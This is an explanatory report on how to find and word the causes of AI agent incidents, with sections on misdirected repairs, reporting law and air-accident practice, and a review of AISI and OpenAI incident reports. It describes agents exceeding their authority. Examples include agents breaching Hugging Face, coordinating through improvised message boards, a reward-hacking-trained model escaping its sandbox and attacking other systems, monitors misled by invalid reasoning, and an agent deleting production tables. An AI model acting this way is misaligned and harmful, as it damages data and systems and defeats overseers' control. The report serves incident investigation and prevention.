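Gaps like these also occur outside AI companies. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* linked the causes of accidents to investigators' recommendations and found causes that no recommendation addressed.

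### Repairing the wrong component

A fix can address the stated cause and still fail if that cause was attributed to the wrong component. This is a particular risk with agents that store what they learn. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 683 papers related to agents that update their own memory, skills, tools or model. It points out that harmless information can become unsafe when an agent saves it and applies it more widely than anyone intended.

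Suppose an employee tells the coding agent that it needn't check tables in a test database before deleting them. The agent saves a note that tables don't need checking, and months later it follows the note and deletes production tables without checking them. The developer sees the deletions and retrains the model to be more careful. But the note is still in the agent's memory, where the retrained model reads it before every task, so the model may well skip the check too. Deleting the note would have been easier and more likely to work.

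Even removing the note may not be enough, because the agent could have copied it into a summary, a shared file or another agent's memory. Chen and colleagues warn that blocking a harmful action may stop an event without repairing its cause. They found little research on whether unsafe material returns once an agent starts learning again. An investigator should therefore check the agent over several later sessions, as well as confirming that its next attempted deletion fails.

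OpenAI's staff may have made the opposite mistake in July. They rebuilt the package store, which cleared the stored messages, but agents soon set up a new message board there. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents, and it thinks this made them more likely to come up with the idea of a message board. If so, the rebuild left the model's trained tendency unchanged.

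Misdirected repair is especially dangerous when a model learns automatically from its own failures. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe such a system for customer service at a food-delivery company. A separate AI model examines the agent's conversations for failures, and a second review has to confirm each one. The system then looks for the cause before anything enters training. Where possible, it replays the conversation and changes the model, the instructions and the tools separately. The cause determines the repair:

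| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| The model's decision | Train the model on a corrected decision |
| A wrong or unclear policy or prompt | Rewrite the policy or prompt |
| A tool, the harness or the routing between components | Repair the software |
| The judge that reported the failure | Recalibrate the judge and discard its verdict |
| Infrastructure, such as a timeout | Restore the service and draw no conclusion about quality |

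If the system can't isolate one cause, it keeps a "multi-cause or unknown label" and holds the case back from training. Otherwise the model might learn to work around a broken tool. For instance, if an order-lookup tool returns old data, a model trained on the resulting complaints might learn to ignore the tool, and would probably keep ignoring it after an engineer repaired it.

When a tool fails first and the model then makes a mistake, CARE sends the case to the people who maintain the tool, because the model was working from bad information. This rule is for choosing what to train on, so an incident report could still count the model's mistake as a cause.

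Over five rounds of training, the rate of confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model the company wanted to replace. It's unclear how much of the drop came from sorting the causes, because Jiang and colleagues compared different training methods but didn't test a version without the sorting.

Their tests show that choosing the right component isn't enough. They trained the model on its corrected mistakes with preference optimisation, a common method that teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. It learned to hand customers to a human immediately and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. With the method they adopted, it passed 94.1%. Investigators who recommend "retraining" without saying how the developer should test the result can't assume a tenfold improvement like the one in the fix calculation.

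### How far a fix reaches

A change to the model can affect every company that uses it, a change to the scaffold affects that scaffold's customers, and a change to one operator's settings affects only that operator. Suppose 500 companies each give the same model 1,000 clean-up tasks a month under the conditions described above. At 20 deletions per company, that makes 10,000 deletions a month.

| Fix | Companies reached | Deletions prevented |
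|---|---|---|
| One operator narrows its credentials | 1 | 1 × 20 = 20 |
| One supplier adds a confirmation step, and its customers' reviewers catch nine in ten | 50 | 50 × 18 = 900 |
| The developer cuts the model's error rate tenfold | 500 | 500 × 18 = 9,000 |

Narrowing the credentials is therefore the best fix for one operator but the least useful of the three for everyone else. 450 companies would have to do it to prevent as many deletions as the retraining does. An operator's report should probably recommend narrowing the credentials, while a report to the developer or a regulator should also recommend work on the model. The operator shouldn't wait for that work, since narrower credentials protect its tables immediately.

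The 9,000 is an upper estimate, because some companies will keep using the old model. Retraining can introduce a new fault, which then reaches every company that upgrades. A scaffold fix can also spread widely if the supplier makes it the default. Replit, for example, built database separation into its platform, so its customers didn't each have to work out how to do it.

But a fix to one scaffold doesn't apply when the model runs in a different one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, ran without OpenAI's production safeguards. Similarly, Anthropic had been tightening its own computing clusters since April, but it admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies, where the incidents it reported in July took place. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow its new practices.

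Fixing training environments may have the widest effect, because it can affect every later model that learns from them. As a test, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that models had cheated in or could have cheated in. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems, and it hadn't misbehaved to the same degree before this training. That is good evidence that training on many flawed environments can cause such behaviour. It doesn't show how much a developer would gain by removing the last few from a mostly sound collection, and finding those takes a lot of work. In April, Anthropic had to freeze changes to its environments for about a month while it rebuilt and checked them, and it flagged more than 10% of them for problems.

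## Writing the causal finding and checking it

A causal finding is the part of an incident report that names the causes and gives the reasons for choosing them. Engineers, regulators, customers and sometimes courts read it, but few will read the evidence behind it. Reporting laws are little help with the wording, because in those laws causation mostly determines whether a company has to report.

### What reporting rules ask about causes

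The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. In a serious incident, an "incident or malfunctioning" of the system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the causal threshold depends on the harm:

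| Kind of incident | What the provider must have established | Latest report after learning of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Death | A causal relationship, or a suspicion of one | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | No separate threshold | 2 days |
| Other serious incidents | A causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days |

METR expects a full root-cause investigation to take weeks or months, so a company will often have to report before it knows the cause. The Act lets the company submit an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

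The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats an incident or malfunction as causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have (the but-for test). A human decision in between doesn't break the causal link, as when a system misreads a medical image and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment.

The but-for test overlooks a failure if the harm would have happened without it, and this limits the reporting duty too. Suppose the agent in the deleted-table case were a high-risk system and the loss counted as serious harm to property. Under the draft, a system malfunctions if it falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation, so a missing confirmation step is a malfunction if the documentation describes one. But the company would have lost the table even with that step, because the operator's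 reviewing system approved everything, so the malfunction isn't "causal". The provider would have to report the incident because of the model's failure to check, but not because of the missing step. Since reporting under the draft is meant to give early warning of harmful patterns, authorities would surely want to hear about the missing step too.

The draft also excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". A supplier could try to avoid reporting by describing the operator's reviewer setting as such an error. The exclusion makes one party's contribution a reason to ignore another's, although both can cause the same loss.

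These passages come from draft guidance and may change. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice presents the draft and a reporting template. It is dated 26 September 2025, although the Act called for guidance by 2 August 2025.

The Act helps investigators more by protecting evidence. A provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples include software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files. A supplier that wants to add a confirmation step the day after a deletion should keep the old version and, if the rule applies, tell the authorities before making the change.

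The rule's start date is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's start date, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it will probably follow the later dates.

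Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

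California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to say even less about causes. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require a harm with a specified cause, such as an injury caused by loss of control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. The developer must report the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, but doesn't have to explain why the incident happened.

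The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a common reporting framework, a voluntary template meant to make reports from different countries comparable. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Those three terms roughly cover the contributions of the developer, the operator and the system. Because they are joined by "or", an event qualifies if any one of them led to the harm, and it can be classed as an incident without establishing which one did.

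### How air accident reports word a cause

Air accident investigators have thought much harder about wording. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets the international standard in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, under which the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The annex defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, and adds that identifying them does not imply fault.

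Annex 13 also defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. This is a probabilistic but-for test. In the case of the deleted table, the lack of a backup passes because a backup would have reduced the harm, but the employee's instruction fails if the system prompt alone was just as likely to lead to the deletion. An investigator who uses this definition should still run the NESS test on any factor that fails it.

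The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) ends its reports with a statement of "probable cause", usually followed by contributing factors. For the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 near Buffalo, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's inappropriate response to a stall warning. The contributing factors included the crew's failure to monitor the airspeed and the airline's inadequate procedures for choosing speeds in icing conditions. Board members disagreed about whether fatigue had contributed, and the statement leaves it out, but Congress ordered new rules on pilot fatigue in 2010.

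The objection to naming a single probable cause is that people remember it and forget the rest. The NTSB also names a probable cause for road accidents, and one example is its finding on the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. The car's software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The full report covers this failure, but the probable-cause statement omits it.

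A short statement forces a board to commit itself and lets researchers compare thousands of accidents. Canada's Transportation Safety Board keeps much of that benefit by listing "findings as to causes and contributing factors" without choosing one probable cause. The Canadian format is safer to copy for agent incidents, where duplicative causes and double omissions are likely to be common.

US law keeps NTSB reports out of civil damages cases, which makes it easier for their writers to be frank. A company that copies the NTSB format for its own incident reports doesn't get that protection, and a writer at OpenAI or Anthropic knows that a claimant's lawyer may quote any sentence.

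### A checklist for the finding

A finding on an agent incident should do the following:

1. State the outcome and what should have happened instead.
2. List every contributor that passes a test, and name the test.
3. Give the evidence and the level of confidence for each contributor separately.
4. For each missing safeguard, state what it would have detected and what people or software would then have done.
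5. Keep causes apart from fault.
6. Say who chose the lead cause, and why.
7. Tie each fix to a contributor, or say that it addresses some other weakness.
8. Declare the period covered, who wrote and edited the finding, and what evidence was missing or withheld.

The third item is easy to get wrong without writing anything false. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter of a textbook on accident analysis, discusses a 1999 fire on the cargo ship *Nanticoke*. Fuel sprayed from a filter on one of the ship's generators and ignited on a hot part of the generator, probably either a tap on the cylinder head or an uncovered exhaust manifold. The charting method had no symbol for alternatives, so the chart gave the generator as the source. This was true, but it hid the uncertainty, and a reader couldn't tell which part to cover. "The scaffold failed" has the same fault if the investigator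 doesn't know whether the system prompt or the permission check was responsible.

The same charting method requires investigators to describe who did what without judgemental adjectives or adverbs, which helps with the fifth item. Investigators can write "the model deleted the table without checking" as a finding, but "recklessly deleted" would add a verdict.

Incidents that look alike may need different fixes. In August 2026, the law firm Lowenstein warned that the summer's three disclosures of agents acting outside their authorised scope involved different control failures, and that treating them as the same problem would lead to the wrong fixes.

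### A finding for the deleted table

Here is a finding that the operator might write. The replay figures are invented, like the rest of the case.

> We, the operator, wrote this finding, which covers January to June. It explains why the agent deleted the billing table from production instead of leaving it alone. It does not assess fault. Two causes pass the but-for test: our credentials reached production (access records, high confidence), and the model did not check whether anything used the table (activity log, high confidence). The employee's task and the system prompt each included an instruction to remove unused tables. Both instructions are NESS causes, but either was enough. The agent deleted the table in 88 of 100 replays without the task's instruction and 86 without the system prompt's (moderate confidence). The missing confirmation step is also a NESS cause (test deletion, high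 confidence). Adding only that step would have produced a request that our reviewing system would have approved. Adding only a human reviewer would not have helped, because the reviewer would have received no request. With both, the reviewer would probably have refused. We name the credentials first because we could have narrowed them ourselves and saved the table. We have now narrowed them, asked the supplier for the confirmation step, assigned a person to review deletions, and reported the missed check to the developer. The supplier withheld its design records.

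The finding lists the missing confirmation step, but not the reviewer setting, as a cause because no request reached the reviewing system. A different causal model could reverse that result, so the full report should include the equations behind the finding.

A faulty finding on the same facts might read as follows, from top to bottom:

| Faulty sentence | Error |
|---|---|
| "An AI agent went rogue and destroyed company data." | "Destroyed" could mean that the table left production or that the company lost it for good, and there is no comparison with what should have happened. |
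| "The root cause was model error." | The writer names no test, gives no reason for the choice and leaves out the credentials, which were equally necessary. |
| "A careless instruction from an employee contributed." | "Careless" is a judgement of fault. The reader also can't tell that the company would have lost the table without the instruction. |
| "The agent has since admitted that it broke the rules." | An agent's later account is weak evidence, and here both sets of instructions had asked for the removal of unused tables. |
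| "A confirmation step would have prevented the loss." | The step would have produced a request, but the reviewing system would have approved it. |
| "The supplier was 13% responsible." | A Shapley value isn't a degree of fault, and the supplier's share is zero under another grouping. |
| "We have retrained our staff and updated our antivirus software." | Changing the employee's request would not have saved the table, and the antivirus update addresses none of the contributors. |
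| "This concludes our review of all the evidence." | The writer hides who carried out the review and that the supplier withheld records. |

### The AISI and OpenAI reports against the checklist

AISI published a short public report with a longer technical one in early August, about a week after the alert. OpenAI published its own report later that month. The entries below concern AISI's public report.

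| Item | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and comparison | Mostly. It counts the unsanctioned actions and finds no evidence of real-world harm, but some of the limits that the agents broke were unwritten. | Mostly. It describes the breach in great detail, but doesn't quote the instructions that the agents broke. |
| Contributors under a named test | Partly. It lists four factors but names no test. | Partly. It has separate lists for security and alignment but names no test. |
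| Evidence and confidence | Partly. It gives evidence against its own explanation, but doesn't count the runs with faulty prompts. | Partly. It gives figures for several factors, but seldom states its confidence. |
| Both counterfactuals | Partly. It says live monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, but not how staff would have responded to a flag. | Partly. It says when its new monitor would have raised an alarm, but not whether staff would have stopped the agents. |
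| Cause apart from fault | Partly. It mixes an admission of slow judgement with the causes. | Partly. It reports staff decisions neutrally, but "rare and unexpected" also works as an excuse. |
| Basis for the lead cause | No. | No. |
| Fixes tied to contributors | Mostly. | Mostly. Most groups of fixes begin with the weakness they address. |
| Scope, authorship, withheld evidence | Mostly. It says that its analysis is unfinished and that it plans an outside review. | Partly. It states its scope and names its advisers, but doesn't list what it withheld. |

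Both reports have gaps in their lists of contributors. AISI calls the open internet access and the disabled classifiers "central to what followed", but its explanation of why the incident happened includes only the internet access. According to Out-Law, the technical report also includes the classifiers. In its security chapter, OpenAI attributes the incident to unexpected coordination between agents, unknown software weaknesses and indirect network paths. It describes a "confluence" of three factors in a separate alignment chapter. A reader has to combine the two lists, and neither includes the restart of 7 July.

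OpenAI did better at ruling out possible causes. It states that the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. It also says that agents' use of other people's Hugging Face accounts on 26 May came from an unrelated workload, and that it has no evidence of a connection to the breach. Readers can tell from these statements that the investigators considered these events.

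On monitoring, AISI had good evidence for the second counterfactual and didn't use it. Its staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July. A diagram from the technical report, described by Willison (2026), gives a 34.5-hour timeline for the main attack, so an alarm in the first few hours would probably have led staff to end it much sooner. It is less clear that a monitor would have raised that alarm. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident in which one of Anthropic's monitors would likely have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. AISI's alert came from unusual network traffic, which doesn't depend on how the model explains its actions.

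Neither organisation explains its choice of lead cause. AISI begins, "Fundamentally, the agent took these actions to complete the task it had been set". But the agents had a task in all 122 runs and took unsanctioned actions in only 10, so having a task can't explain why those 10 went wrong. Willison puts the set-up first and finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled classifiers. But both conditions applied throughout the exercise, so they can't explain why only some agents took part. OpenAI's factors fit the differences between agents better, since those with harder tasks and longer reasoning were more likely to take part.

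Both organisations also defend themselves while explaining the causes. AISI admits that it was slow to revisit its view of the risk, but calls its configuration common practice in the field. OpenAI reports in one sentence that on-call staff advised that the June run did not need to stop, but does not say what they knew or why they gave that advice. It does disclose that the security company CrowdStrike, which helped validate the key findings, was among the outside experts it hired to assist its lawyers. Readers should know this when they weigh that validation.

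AISI and OpenAI both left room for others to correct them. AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review. It also filled one gap in the August report by running later replays to test whether the model's mistaken belief mattered. OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage, so others may still be able to replay the Hugging Face attack with the original model if OpenAI allows it.
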